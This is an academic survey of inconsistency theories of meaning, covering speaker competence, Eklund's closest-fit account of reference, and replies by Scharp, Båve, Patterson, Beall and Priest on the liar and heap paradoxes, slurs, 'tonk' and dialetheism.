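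Eklund doesn't need a strict link between understanding and acceptance, because a speaker can have a disposition that she never acts on. Båve thinks that Williamson's arguments misunderstand what defenders of such links mean by "disposition". They mean something closely tied to the claim that a person who understands "true" would accept an instance of the T-schema if she had no reason against it. Peter passes a test of this kind, since he would presumably accept that every vixen is a vixen if he had neither his theory of "every" nor his theory about foxes. McGee too would presumably accept every instance of modus ponens if he had never thought of the election.

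If Peter has held his views for so long that he would still hesitate after giving them up, the test would require Båve to say that Peter no longer understands one of the words. Båve's reply then depends on an intuition that Williamson's cases were meant to undermine.

Eklund has two other replies. The first is to Williamson's argument that McGee can't be relying on other speakers to give "if" its meaning, because McGee is himself an expert on conditionals. Eklund answers that McGee relies on other speakers if his word has its customary meaning only because of his relations to them, and this could be so even if he knows more about conditionals than they do.

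His other reply distinguishes a speaker's explicit theory of a word from whatever guides her use of it. McGee may have a mistaken theory, but his competence is not in doubt if he goes on using "if" as other people do. It is no longer obvious that he is fully competent if the theory has changed his use in ways that matter. McGee's counterexamples involve an "if" sentence inside another "if" sentence, so his theory need not affect what he infers from "If it's Sunday, the shop is shut."

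The same reply can be made about experts on the liar and the heap. Eklund concludes that, as far as this problem goes, the inconsistency theory is defensible if conceptual-role theories are. That will not reassure anyone who thinks Williamson has refuted both. The two theories' positions also differ slightly. McGee is a problem for a conceptual-role theorist only if he is wrong about modus ponens. According to the inconsistency theory, the experts who reject some principle involved in the liar are right to do so, which makes it more awkward to question their competence.

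### "Boche" and the people who refuse to use it

The problem takes a different form with slurs. Dummett discussed "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, as a word with two rules of inference. The first goes from "He is German" to "He is a Boche", and the second from "He is a Boche" to "He is cruel". Anyone who follows both rules will infer "He is cruel" from "He is German".

The philosopher Robert Brandom pointed out that it's hard to object to this while using the word. A critic can't say that there are no Boches, because by the first rule this would imply that there are no Germans. He also can't say that there are Boches but they aren't cruel, because by the second rule, calling them Boches commits him to saying that they are cruel. According to Brandom, he can only refuse to use the word. Boghossian went further and held that someone unwilling to make these inferences does not possess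 the concept.

Williamson replied that people who are not xenophobic understand "Boche" very well, which is why they find it offensive. This case is harder for the theory than McGee's. McGee presumably had a disposition to use modus ponens before he found his counterexample, but the critic of "Boche" may never have been inclined to infer cruelty from nationality, so his other beliefs would have no disposition to override. In *Understanding as Endorsing an Inference*, Jorgensen (2008) defends Brandom's approach against a different objection, but agrees that bad inferences of this kind are a problem for the idea that to understand is to endorse.

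The best reply uses Eklund's distinction between understanding a word and using it. Someone can know how to play chess even if he only uses his chess pieces for draughts. Similarly, a person might need certain dispositions to use a word with an inconsistent meaning, but could understand the word just by knowing, perhaps tacitly, what dispositions using it would require. The critic of "Boche" knows what inference its users make but does not make it herself. One could also treat the inference to cruelty as a prejudice common among the word's users rather than as part of its meaning.

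This works for "Boche", but not for "true". Experts on the liar paradox still call statements true in everyday conversation, so Eklund has to explain how someone can reject a principle and still use the word with the meaning that the principle helps to give it.

### Obeying inconsistent orders

Eklund's explanation compares using a language to employing a theory. A physicist who has some reason to employ a theory she knows to be inconsistent can do so by reasoning as though she believed it. She need not believe it, or even be disposed to believe it. If using a language is similar, a speaker needs to treat the language's constitutive principles in the right way, and understanding the language is being able to do so.

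Treating a principle as if one believed it may well be enough for competence, but it can't be necessary. A speaker who encounters the liar paradox may be justified in rejecting a principle, which is hardly treating it as if she believed it. Eklund thinks there is no simple way to state how a competent speaker must treat a principle, and offers an analogy instead.

Suppose an assistant has decided to do whatever her employer says, and he tells her to announce every visitor at once and never to interrupt his meetings. If a visitor arrives during a meeting, she will disobey at least one instruction whatever she does. But if she hesitates, or does what seems closest to what he wanted, perhaps by slipping a note under the door, her behaviour shows that she is still trying to obey. She would no longer be trying if she noticed the conflict and decided to ignore his instructions from then on. According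 to Eklund, a speaker who sees that the principles for "true" conflict can likewise show that she still aims to follow them, by hesitating or by looking for the nearest consistent course.

The analogy makes it plausible that a person can be guided by principles she knows to be inconsistent, but it is less helpful with borderline cases. A logician who has adopted a restricted T-schema might be trying to get as close as she can to the original principle, or she might have replaced it with a better one. Her everyday remarks about what is true would be the same either way, so without an independent way to tell these cases apart, it is hard to test the claim that every fully competent speaker treats the principles in the right way.

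### Competence as a relation to a truth theory

Other inconsistency theorists have tried to describe the speaker's state of mind more exactly. They start from Donald Davidson's idea that a theory of meaning for a language can be a truth theory. Such a theory has axioms about individual words, from which one can derive a theorem like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for every sentence. Competence with a language would then be some relation to its truth theory.

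Because of the liar paradox, the theorems of a semantic theory for English cannot all be true. Competence therefore can't consist in knowing them all, since nobody can know something untrue, but it could still consist in believing them. Eklund notes that names without a bearer raise a similar difficulty. Astronomers once posited a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. If "Vulcan is hot" is neither true nor false, then the theorem "'Vulcan is hot' is true if and only if Vulcan is hot" is arguably also neither true nor false. Like McGee, philosophers who refuse on principle to believe such theorems would count as incompetent if competence required belief.

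J. A. Foster raised a counterpart to the problem about bachelors. He objected to Davidson that a person could know everything the theorems state without knowing that the theory is interpretive, meaning that each theorem remains true when we replace "is true if and only if" with "means that". Eklund suggests that a follower of Davidson might identify competence with tacitly believing that the theory is interpretive, which a speaker can do without believing that the theory is true. He doesn't endorse this suggestion, and doubts that ordinary speakers have such a complicated attitude.

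Ludwig's theory of meaning relies on the same gap. Badici and Ludwig argue that because the theory only mentions a truth theory, it need not be committed to the truth theory's axioms. Ludwig (2002) claimed in *What is the Role of a Truth Theory in a Meaning Theory?* that this avoids the problems of paradox and vagueness. But Scharp (2010) objects in *Replacing Truth* that the proposal generates infinitely many correct but incompatible specifications of what a liar sentence means.

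Patterson instead uses Noam Chomsky's notion of cognizing. A speaker cognizes a theory if her language faculty represents it, whether or not she believes it. This suits the inconsistency theory well, because a theory could remain in the speaker's language faculty after she had stopped believing parts of it.

Eklund's counterexample is a race of Martians who use English words exactly as we do but process language in a completely different way. It seems possible that they speak our language without cognizing the theory we cognize. One might reply that cognizing the theory is one way to be competent, and that the Martians have another. This would be good enough for many purposes, but an inconsistency theorist wants to show that competence itself leads speakers into paradox, so she needs to know what every competent speaker must have.

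The remaining candidate is that the principles must seem true to a competent speaker. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. In the same way, the T-schema could still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it. Against this, Eklund imagines a person who calls only white things "white" and only black things "black", but the feelings that go with the words are switched for him. When he calls a kettle "white", it feels to him as if he is calling it black. He may even have lived alone all his life, with nobody to defer to. He seems fully competent because he applies the words just as other people do, though Eklund allows that we may not want to say he understands them.

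Scharp gives a more ordinary counterexample from Newtonian mechanics, in which an object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity and is the same in every frame of reference. Together these principles imply that momentum divided by velocity is the same in every frame, which relativity denies. Scharp possesses the Newtonian concept but feels no temptation to believe both principles. They seem to him only approximately true, and only in certain circumstances.

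Theories based on cognition have difficulties apart from these counterexamples. Emma Borg also thinks that cognition of a semantic theory underpins competence, and Pinder, in *Borg's Minimalism and the Problem of Paradox*, argues that the liar paradox is a serious problem for her reasons. Patterson accepts that on his view English sentences, strictly speaking, have no meaning. Eklund adds that the approach doesn't extend to the heap paradox. In a truth theory, the axiom for "bald" is only that the word is true of something if and only if that thing is bald. Axioms for precise words have the same form, so cognizing the axiom can't explain why we find it compelling that one hair makes no difference to whether someone is bald.

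### Otto's lost disposition

Scharp argues against requiring a disposition to accept the principles. He invented the concept "rable", which applies to anything that is a table and fails to apply to anything red. These principles conflict only over red tables. In his example, Otto learns the concept, notices the inconsistency, and gets rid of his disposition to accept its constitutive principles because he thinks rational people should avoid contradictions. If possessing a concept requires the disposition, Otto no longer has the concept. But it is hard to see how he could have lost it, since he knows exactly what is wrong with it. Requiring only that he once had the disposition would seem to imply that nobody could ever lose a concept.

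Båve replies that "understand" has two senses. If Otto has no disposition to use "rable" in any way, he does not understand it in the proper sense. But he may know everything about it, including which dispositions a person would need to understand it. According to Båve, people easily mistake knowing all about a concept for possessing it. A linguist could likewise describe a dialect perfectly without being able to speak it.

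This reply works best if Otto gives up the word completely. But Scharp's story allows Otto to keep calling brown tables "rables" while keeping quiet about the red ones. He would then have some dispositions to use the word, but not the ones that lead to contradiction. Eklund could say that Otto still treats the principles in the right way, by doing what comes closest to following them. Båve would have to say either that Otto still has the disposition but inhibits it, or that he now uses a slightly different word.

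Boghossian, following a suggestion of Frank Ramsey, tried to avoid such problems by making the principles conditional. A constitutive principle for "mass" would then be "If objects have mass, then an object's mass is the same in every frame of reference". Someone who thinks that nothing has Newtonian mass can accept this. Scharp replies that the conditional explains nothing about how that person uses the word, because they reject the "if" clause but still use "mass" in many situations in accordance with the "then" clause.

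Scharp's own solution replaces the psychological relation with an epistemic one. Tyler Burge used "entitlement" for a warrant that a person can have without evidence or being able to identify its source. Entitlement is defeasible, so she loses it if she finds a reason for doubt. Scharp calls a person quasi-entitled to a principle when she would be entitled to it if she had no evidence against it. He proposes that someone possesses a concept if and only if she is quasi-entitled to its constitutive principles. Otto is quasi-entitled to the principles for "rable" whatever his dispositions, so he still possesses the concept.

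On this account, people can possess a concept without believing its constitutive principles, which need not be true. Scharp distinguishes these principles by their role in interpretation. When a speaker denies a principle that the hearer takes to be constitutive, the denial is a "red flag". If someone says that a certain bachelor is married, we suspect that he means something else by "bachelor" instead of simply accepting what he says. But if he knows that most people treat the principle as constitutive, and has a good reason to think the concept defective, we can take him to mean what everyone else means and set the principle aside for the rest of the conversation.

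This describes how we treat experts on the liar well, but quasi-entitlement has a problem. Scharp thinks the entitlement comes from the cognitive achievement of acquiring the concept. If the two rules for "Boche" are constitutive of a concept, it seems to follow that someone who acquires it, and has no evidence about Germans either way, is entitled to infer that they are cruel. Surely learning a slur can't justify anyone in believing that. Eklund and Båve avoid this problem because they require only a disposition. They also explain more directly why the paradoxes are convincing, whereas Scharp has to add that people who possess a concept and see no reason to doubt its principles will almost certainly believe them.

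### Competence and common knowledge

Each of these accounts assumes that some principles belong to a word's meaning and others do not. In *Not so deep inconsistency*, Beall and Priest (2007) asked Eklund what distinguishes the two kinds and presented him with a dilemma. Either speakers have the dispositions involved in competence because they already grasp what the words mean, or it is a brute fact about competence that speakers have them.

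Eklund agrees that he cannot give the first answer, so he has to explain how brute dispositions of competence differ from dispositions that come from ordinary belief. Every competent speaker is disposed to accept that the world is more than one minute old, but this doesn't seem to be part of what "world" or "minute" means. Beall and Priest considered several ways of drawing the line:

- How people learned the claim does not settle the matter. Most of us were told that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and we were also told that one is a number.
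- Behaviour is not much help. One person may accept that witches have intercourse with the devil because he takes it to be true by definition, and another because he takes it to be a fact about witches, yet it is hard to tell them apart.
- Nor can we leave it to the speakers. Someone who thinks it is part of the meaning of "pigs" that pigs can fly is simply mistaken.

Burge's objection left this same problem unsolved, and it now arises for dispositions. Eklund answers that every conceptual-role theory faces it, and that he can borrow any solution those theories have. As a model he uses Christopher Peacocke's idea of a "primitively compelling" inference. Roughly, a thinker finds such an inference compelling and does not think that it needs further justification, even in principle. We could support our belief that the world is more than a minute old by mentioning our memories or the tea that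 has gone cold, but we have nothing similar to mention in support of "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The principles that lead to the liar paradox can all be primitively compelling, even though they have an absurd consequence.

Peacocke's idea handles this example well, but it may treat too many principles as required for competence. Many people have found the principle that every event has a cause compelling and in no need of justification, but physicists who doubt it seem to understand "event" and "cause". Eklund says that he doesn't mean to subscribe to Peacocke's view, so he has shown where an answer might come from without giving one. Båve's test also gives the right result about the age of the world. If someone suspended judgment about it for no reason, we would think him an odd sceptic, but we wouldn't think his English was poor. However, the test works only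 if we can already judge who understands a word, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Beall and Priest raised two further objections to the brute-fact answer. The first is that if people differ in their dispositions, and nothing distinguishes the dispositions that matter, they all seem to speak different languages. Eklund replies that conceptual-role theorists can appeal to deference, since two people can share a word even if one of them uses it with its customary meaning only by relying on others. The second objection is that the meaning of a sentence should depend on the meanings of its parts, but dispositions don't combine in this way. Speakers may be disposed to accept that Sherlock Holmes was either right-handed or left-handed without being disposed to accept either alternative. Eklund says only that this difficulty, whether or not it is serious, arises for every conceptual-role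 theory.

A different kind of rival accepts that competence involves dispositions, but holds that it comes in degrees and that a speaker needs to accept only sufficiently many instances of a principle. McGee then counts as competent without any appeal to overridden dispositions. Conceptual-role theorists who adopted this view could keep most of what they say about meaning. Inconsistency theorists would lose much more, because the liar contradiction depends on a single instance of the T-schema, and competent speakers would not have to accept any particular instance.

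Båve objects that this view can't explain why people, including logicians, still find each step in a paradox valid after concluding that one step must be wrong. People can give up other firm beliefs, and on this view giving up a step should be no harder. Their reaction is evidence against the view, but it doesn't quite settle the question. We learn the T-schema as a pattern, so a faulty instance could seem plausible because it fits the pattern, even if nobody had to accept that instance to understand "true".

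The objection to the first half of Beall and Priest's dilemma applies only to the inconsistency theory. Suppose the meaning of "true" makes some instances of the T-schema true and others not. Beall and Priest imagine a speaker who is disposed to accept only the true ones. On Eklund's account she doesn't fully understand "true", although she seems to grasp it better than anybody else. A theorist who thinks that constitutive principles are always true never has to say this.

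But it is doubtful that anyone could have this speaker's dispositions just because she understood the word. As Scharp emphasises, whether a sentence containing "true" is paradoxical can depend on facts an ordinary speaker does not know. Someone might write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without knowing which room he is in. The instance of the T-schema for that sentence is harmless if he is in room 102 but leads to a contradiction if he is in room 101, and he cannot find out which room he is in by reflecting on "true". The most we can expect is that he accepts the instance until he reads the number on the door, which is how someone with Eklund's defeasible disposition would behave. The imagined speaker is a clearer threat if she rejects the instance for L itself. Even then, we would want to know whether she had noticed the contradiction, because otherwise she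 could give no reason for rejecting the instance.

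## What a word refers to when its principles cannot all be true

A disposition to accept the T-schema may explain why people find the liar argument convincing, but it does not determine which sentences are true. That depends on the semantic value of "true". Conceptual-role theorists usually hold that a word's semantic value is whatever ensures that the inferences competent speakers accept all preserve truth. Eklund cannot say this about "true" or "heap", because nothing makes all of their principles correct. He instead holds that the semantic values of our expressions are the ones that make the meaning-constitutive principles as nearly correct as possible. A sentence is correct if it is true, and a rule of inference is correct if it is valid.

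### Closest fit

Eklund bases this rule on two assumptions. The first, which he calls "respect", is that semantic values make speakers' judgments as correct as possible, other things equal. The second, "approximation", is that some judgments carry more weight than others, so the best semantic values need not make the largest number of judgments correct. He thinks nearly everyone who writes about the paradoxes already relies on both assumptions. They admit that their accounts of truth conditions can't fit every intuition, then argue about whose account comes closest.

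Respect is a weaker assumption than the principle of charity, on which an interpreter should take people's beliefs to be mostly true. Charity could explain why semantic values fit what speakers accept, but Eklund doesn't need any particular explanation. He also allows that other things help fix reference. For example, "water" refers to a certain substance partly because that substance caused people to use the word as they do. Such facts can rule out some candidates that the principles alone would allow.

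His model is David Lewis's account of the terms in scientific theories. Lewis divided thermodynamics into a claim that some quantity behaves, near enough, as physicists say entropy behaves, and a stipulation that "entropy" names that quantity, if there is one. Because the match only has to be near enough, "entropy" can refer to something even if physicists are wrong about some of the details. In general, a term in a false theory refers to whatever best deserves the name, provided it deserves the name well enough. Lewis and Frank Jackson extended this account to everyday words. They treated the platitudes that people accept about colour, for example, as a folk theory of colour. On this approach, the T-schema is part of our folk theory of truth, which is false, and "true" refers to whatever comes closest to making that theory true.

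Scientists have often referred to things they were wrong about, which counts against the alternative view that a term in a false theory refers to nothing. Eklund notes that eliminativists, who argue that there are no beliefs or desires because our folk theory of the mind is false, face the same choice. They must either assume that any falsehood in a theory deprives its terms of reference, which is very implausible, or show that the folk theory is wildly wrong.

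According to Eklund, a principle can help fix a word's reference even if nobody believes it. This answers an apparent problem with treating such principles as a folk theory, since a folk theory consists of things that people believe. Suppose primary schools taught the heap paradox, so that everybody knew that one hair can make the difference between being bald and not being bald. Nobody would believe the tolerance principle any more, but the meaning of "bald" would not have to change. Speakers need only treat the principle as fixing reference, by classifying people in a way that makes it as nearly true as possible.

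### A village with a hundred home-owners

A made-up example, which comes from none of these philosophers, shows what the rule does and does not settle. Suppose that in a certain village, anyone competent with the word "resident" is disposed to accept two principles:

- **Ownership:** every home-owner is a resident.
- **Voting:** nobody who votes elsewhere is a resident.

The village has 100 home-owners, and 3 of them vote elsewhere. Like the rule of the secretaries' club, these principles are consistent in themselves but conflict with the facts. No set of people includes every owner and excludes everyone who votes elsewhere, so we have to find the set that comes closest.

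We might start by counting how many principles each assignment makes true, giving each principle equal weight. Counting all 100 owners as residents makes only Ownership true, and counting only the 97 who vote in the village makes only Voting true, so these two assignments tie. An assignment that counts just one or two of the outside voters as residents does worse, because it makes both principles false.

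This count is too crude, however. If nobody in the village is a resident, Voting is still true, so that absurd assignment also scores one. We can exclude it if we break ties by counting the exceptions to the false principle, which leaves only the two sensible assignments. Ownership has 3 exceptions if the 97 are the residents, and 100 if nobody is.

Alternatively, we could count instances from the start. Ownership has 100 instances, one for each owner, and Voting has 3, one for each outside voter. Leaving out any of the other 97 owners would make an instance of Ownership false and gain nothing. Counting an outside voter as a resident makes an instance of Voting false, and leaving her out makes an instance of Ownership false. The eight ways of sorting the three outside voters therefore tie, since each makes 100 of the 103 instances true.

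Now suppose that an exception to Ownership is twice as bad as an exception to Voting. If we exclude *k* of the outside voters, the weighted total of exceptions is 2*k* + (3 − *k*), or 3 + *k*. This is lowest when *k* is zero, so the single best assignment makes all 100 owners residents.

| Measure of closeness | Best assignments | The 97 | The 3 outside voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole principles, equal weights, exceptions break ties | 2 | Residents | All residents or all non-residents |
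| Instances, equal weights | 8 | Residents | Any combination |
| Instances, Ownership counts double | 1 | Residents | Residents |

On all three of these measures, the 97 are residents. Eklund gives the same kind of answer to what he calls the problem of discipline, which is to explain why people use "true" without difficulty if its principles conflict. He expects the sentences we ordinarily use to have the same truth value under every best assignment. "'Snow is white' is true" is like the claim that someone who owns a house in the village and votes there is a resident. If speakers aim to say what is true, and implicitly grasp how to make the principles as nearly correct as possible, they will agree about such sentences.

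Even this answer depends on the measure, since the crude count did not settle whether the 97 are residents. The disputed cases depend on the measure much more. Only the last measure in the table gives a definite answer about whether a particular outside voter is a resident. The sentence "Either all three outside voters are residents or none of them is" is true under both of the assignments that tie when we count whole principles, but under only two of the eight that tie when we count instances.

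Eklund admits that talk of closeness is loose and vague, and he does not supply a measure. Beall and Priest consider this a pressing problem. Speakers almost certainly differ in the relevant dispositions, and it is often vague whether a person accepts something, so it is unclear exactly what we are supposed to maximise.

Eklund does give an argument for some of the weights. If we gave up the claim that large differences in height sometimes matter to whether someone is tall, the word "tall" would no longer sort people, whereas if we gave up the claim that tiny differences never matter, it would sort them much as we thought it did, but with a sharp boundary somewhere. So it is more important to keep obviously tall people in the extension of "tall", and obviously short people out, than to avoid a sharp boundary. This argument works well when one of the candidates would make the word useless.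 It would not help us choose between Ownership and Voting, since "resident" could still sort people whichever we favoured.

### When several assignments are equally good

Eklund calls an assignment of semantic values acceptable if no other assignment does better at making the meaning-constitutive principles correct. A word may have one acceptable assignment or many. In 1970, Lewis held that if several candidates tie for closest, the term does not refer. In the village example, "resident" would then refer to nothing because of three people, although nobody doubts the status of the other 97. In 1993, Bedard proposed that such a term is instead indeterminate in reference, with a different semantic value under each acceptable assignment. Lewis agreed in 1997, except where the indeterminacy would be too wild. Eklund sides with Bedard and the later Lewis.

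The Newtonian concept of mass is a real example. Its two principles are that mass is the same in every frame and that it equals momentum divided by velocity. In modern physics, rest mass satisfies only the first principle and relativistic mass only the second. Eklund thinks that both quantities come equally close to satisfying what Newtonians believed about mass, so their word "mass" did not determinately refer to either.

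Philosophers more often explain indeterminacy by saying that a word's meaning is incomplete. According to supervaluationists, our rules for "heap" leave some piles undecided. There are many ways of completing the rules, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. Eklund's indeterminacy instead arises because a word's principles conflict. The village example illustrates both kinds. The two principles imply nothing about a tenant who votes locally, since she neither owns a home nor votes elsewhere, but they contradict each other about an owner who votes elsewhere. We could decide either way about the tenant without violating either principle, whereas any decision about the owner would violate one of them.

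Eklund finds the same overdetermination in puzzles about personal identity. In one such puzzle, surgeons move each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up. It seems that a person can survive losing half her brain, and that her survival cannot depend on what happens to the other half. But she cannot be identical to two different people. Eklund suggests that there are at least three acceptable assignments: she is the first patient, the second, or neither. He doesn't expect an argument to show which one is right.

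Eklund draws a similar conclusion about rival theories of truth. Saul Kripke's theory builds up the set of true sentences in stages and leaves the liar sentence neither true nor false, while Gupta and Belnap's revision theory classifies it as unstable. Eklund thinks both may come as close as possible to satisfying our principles about truth. In that case, it would be indeterminate which correctly describes what "true" applies to. This would explain why neither seems fully satisfactory, and why people who work on the liar and heap paradoxes often say that any solution must be partly a matter of stipulation. It would be strange to stipulate semantic values for words that already have them, unless the existing principles permit several.

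For Eklund, a *theory* of the liar assigns semantic values to the sentences in the paradox, while a *philosophy* of the liar explains why the paradox arises. He claims to have a philosophy but no theory. Beall and Priest object that this leaves him "out of the game". His central claim is that some instances of the T-schema are not true, and without a theory of truth, we can't tell what follows from it. The objection has some force, because theories of truth differ on what follows from calling something "not true". But if several theories are tied for best, Eklund can't be expected to choose one. He could still say that a consequence is settled if it holds on all of the best theories, but he would need the missing measure to identify those theories.

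This kind of indeterminacy is compatible with classical logic. Every acceptable assignment for "heap" may draw a sharp line, though not all in the same place. "Five hundred grains make a heap" would then be either true or false under each assignment, but might be true under some and false under others. The usual objection is that a sharp line violates tolerance. Eklund replies that every account must violate it. Even if truth comes in degrees, there is a last pile of which "heap" is completely true, and removing one grain from it makes a difference. He regards classical logic as one serious possibility, with the advantage that it keeps the principles for "and", "or" and "not" correct as far as the heap paradox is concerned.

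### A word with rules but no semantic value

The best candidate may also not be good enough. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", which joins two sentences and has two rules:

- From P, infer "P tonk Q".
- From "P tonk Q", infer Q.

By the first rule, "Snow is white" implies "Snow is white tonk pigs can fly". By the second, that sentence implies "Pigs can fly". Since P and Q can be any sentences, both rules can be valid only if every sentence implies every other. Eklund says that the rules are still constitutive of the meaning of "tonk", but that the word has no semantic value, because no assignment comes "even remotely close" to satisfying them. Someone could therefore understand "tonk" perfectly, although it contributes nothing to the truth conditions of sentences.

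This verdict seems right, but it is not obvious how it follows from Eklund's rule. If "tonk" had the semantic value of "or", its first rule would be valid, and if it had that of "and", its second rule would be. Either way, one of the two rules is correct, and we could do no better for "resident" when we counted whole principles. Even if we went through the four combinations of truth and falsity for P and Q, we would find that the rules conflict in only one, where P is true and Q is false.

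A better explanation is that only the two rules help to determine what "tonk" refers to, since nobody makes everyday judgments with it that an assignment could preserve. The rules are also useful only if they are reliable, and if "tonk" meant "or", we could not safely use the second rule unless we already knew that Q was true. The T-schema, by contrast, holds for all the sentences that people usually discuss and fails in isolated cases. If this is why "true" has a semantic value and "tonk" has none, then a measure of closeness must take into account how much of a word's use an assignment preserves, not just how many of its principles come out correct.

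### Other verdicts on inconsistent words

Some philosophers who accept that competence can involve inconsistent principles reject the idea of a closest fit. In *Inconsistency theories*, Patterson calls a theory simple if it implies that expressions with inconsistent principles are meaningless, and complex if it implies that they have meanings. He defends a simple theory and argues that complex theories are incompatible with truth-conditional semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true.

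He adds that a simple theory is coherent only if the inconsistent claims that speakers are inclined to accept are about what expressions mean. One reason to think so is that if "true" is meaningless, a sentence containing it expresses no claim, so a speaker has nothing inconsistent to accept. Claims about what a word means avoid this difficulty because they only mention the word, and a speaker can believe that a word means something when it means nothing.

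Eklund accepts that pull is incompatible with identifying competence with knowledge of truth conditions. He avoids Patterson's conclusion by separating what a speaker understands from the semantic value of the word. He then needs a theory of how the two are connected, which is why closeness matters so much to his view. Patterson does not need to say which assignment is best, but he has to explain how a witness can inform a jury by calling someone's statement true if "true" has no meaning. He might answer that people who share the same mistaken beliefs about what words mean can coordinate their behaviour as well as people whose beliefs are correct. This answer could explain how the jury reacts, but it would not explain how the witness could be right.

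One can also hold that an inconsistent word has a meaning but applies to nothing. Eklund reports that Peter Unger defended this view of vague predicates, on which there are no heaps and no bald men. The corresponding view of "true" is that no sentence is true, and in the village example it is that nobody is a resident. This view satisfies every principle about when a word does not apply, but it gives up nearly everything speakers use the word to say. Anyone who takes respect seriously will reject it, though Unger could reply that a word applies only to things that meet all of its conditions.

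Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, takes the less drastic view that people can legitimately use the concept of truth in most situations, even though it is inconsistent. A linguist's description of what "true" applies to can't fit all of speakers' judgments, because those judgments are inconsistent. Scharp therefore proposes that "true" is assessment-sensitive. A sentence containing it expresses the same content whoever utters it, but whether that content is true can depend on the context of the person assessing it.

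For "resident", this would mean that an outside voter is a resident as assessed in one context, such as a meeting about property, but not as assessed in another, such as an election. Eklund would say that both classifications are acceptable in either context. Scharp can give definite answers where Eklund finds indeterminacy, but he needs evidence that the answer depends on the context of assessment. He concedes that the usual evidence is missing for "true". When two people disagree about whether a statement is true, they don't conclude that perhaps both are right, as they might about whether a dish is tasty. He argues instead from the claim that the concept of truth is inconsistent, and he says he would defer to linguists if their tests went against him.

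### Why should non-contradiction weigh most?

None of these views allows a contradiction to be true, but dialetheism does. Graham Priest argues for it partly by defending each assumption in the liar argument. If all of them are correct, so is the conclusion that L is both true and not true. Eklund replies that Priest's arguments show at most that the assumptions are meaning-constitutive. The law of non-contradiction, which rules out anything of the form "A and not A", may be meaning-constitutive too. If it is, we have to violate one of these principles whether we accept the liar argument or reject it, and the correct response depends on which violation is least serious.

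Eklund originally thought this question needed little discussion. He wrote that the law is so well entrenched that whenever it appears to clash with another principle, the other principle must be given up. Beall and Priest ask what "entrenched" means here. If it means that people believe the law very strongly, that is not enough, because a madman may believe very strongly that he is a saucepan while also seeing that he is not shaped like one, and we would not resolve that conflict in favour of the stronger belief. If it means that people have good reasons to believe the law, someone has to give those reasons, and Beall and Priest think the only sustained defence, Aristotle's, is terrible.

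It might also mean that we could not give up the law without revising most of our other beliefs. Beall and Priest deny this too. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. This logic still allows classical reasoning about any consistent situation. They compare accepting inconsistent situations to discovering another country, which leaves our beliefs about our own country unchanged. Many less entrenched principles can also together outweigh a deeply entrenched one. People gave up the entrenched belief that the earth does not move, for example. A theory that keeps the whole T-schema and allows contradictions is also simpler than its consistent rivals, many of which use elaborate hierarchies and then face strengthened versions of the liar.

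Some of these points bear more on what we should believe than on what our words refer to. Nobody accepts the madman's belief that he is a saucepan by virtue of understanding "saucepan", so the belief has no weight in Eklund's procedure. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory of the world to another, but it is less clear that a word refers to whatever gives us the simplest theory. Still, Beall and Priest are right that Eklund assigned a weight to the law without explaining where the weight comes from.

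Beall and Priest's boldest suggestion is that we don't have to choose. In Priest's logic LP, a sentence can be both true and false. Suppose "L is true" is such a sentence. Then its negation is also both true and false, and so is the contradiction "L is true and L is not true". The negation of this contradiction is an instance of the law of non-contradiction, and it too is both true and false. Since it is at least true, a dialetheist can accept it, along with every other instance of the law, while also accepting the contradiction. She must give up the claim that if A and not A, then B, for any B. But Beall and Priest point out that most speakers reject this claim when they hear it, so accepting it is hardly part of competence.

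Eklund noticed this possibility, and he answers that the principle governing "not" may be the stronger one that instances of the law are true and not also false. A dialetheist cannot respect this principle. LP also invalidates an inference that is as good a candidate as any for being part of the meaning of "or" and "not". Anyone would infer from "The keys are in the car or in the house" and "They are not in the car" that the keys are in the house. But if "The keys are in the car" were both true and false, and "The keys are in the house" were only false, both premises would be true and the conclusion would not.

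Beall and Priest can reply that the inference is safe in every consistent situation, which includes all situations involving keys. But their opponents can also say that the T-schema is safe for every sentence that isn't paradoxical. Each side keeps all the principles in ordinary cases and makes an exception to one in paradoxical cases. They are like two villagers who agree about the 97 but disagree about whether exceptions to Ownership are worse than exceptions to Voting.

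One way to break the tie is to consider what speakers reject. Beall and Priest agree that nobody can both reject every contradiction and accept some, but they object that Eklund defines competence only in terms of what speakers are disposed to accept. Båve's version of the theory fills this gap by including a disposition to reject contradictions. This helps only if that disposition is part of competence. Beall and Priest suspect that it may come from education, and that people accept the law of non-contradiction so readily because they have never thought about liar sentences. Even if the disposition is part of competence, we would need to know how to weigh it against dispositions to accept other things.

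Eklund concedes that he has not conclusively ruled out dialetheism. Priest could still argue that no meaning-constitutive principle counts against true contradictions, or that an assignment of semantic values that allows them comes closest to satisfying the principles we have. But Priest presents true contradictions as inevitable at the limits of thought. If Eklund is right about how words get their semantic values, the existence of true contradictions depends on rather specific features of our language. Another community might have learned the word "not" without becoming disposed to reject contradictions, and Priest's theory could then be correct about their word "true" even if it is wrong about ours.

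## Would an inconsistent meaning commit speakers to everything?

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. So if understanding "true" disposes a speaker to accept the steps of the liar argument, it may seem to commit her to every sentence of her language, including "Pigs can fly". "True" would then have the same defect as "tonk", whose rules allow a speaker to infer any sentence from any other.

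The word "commit" is ambiguous here. Critics have used it to mean that every sentence would be true, that speakers would accept every sentence, or that speakers ought to accept every sentence. An inconsistency theorist needs a different answer to each.

### Two derivations of an arbitrary sentence

The liar argument ended with the claims that L is true and that L is not true. With two more rules, we can derive any sentence from these claims. Disjunction introduction lets us infer "A or B" from A. Disjunctive syllogism lets us infer B from "A or B" and "not A". For B we can use an example from Båve, "The number of stars is odd", which hardly anyone believes or disbelieves.

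| Line | Statement | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L is true. | Liar argument |
| 2 | L is not true. | Liar argument |
| 3 | L is true or the number of stars is odd. | Disjunction introduction, from 1 |
| 4 | The number of stars is odd. | Disjunctive syllogism, from 2 and 3 |

Logicians call the inference from a contradiction to an arbitrary sentence "explosion". It is fairly easy to resist. Most people refuse to accept lines 1 and 2 together, and Priest, who accepts both, rejects disjunctive syllogism.

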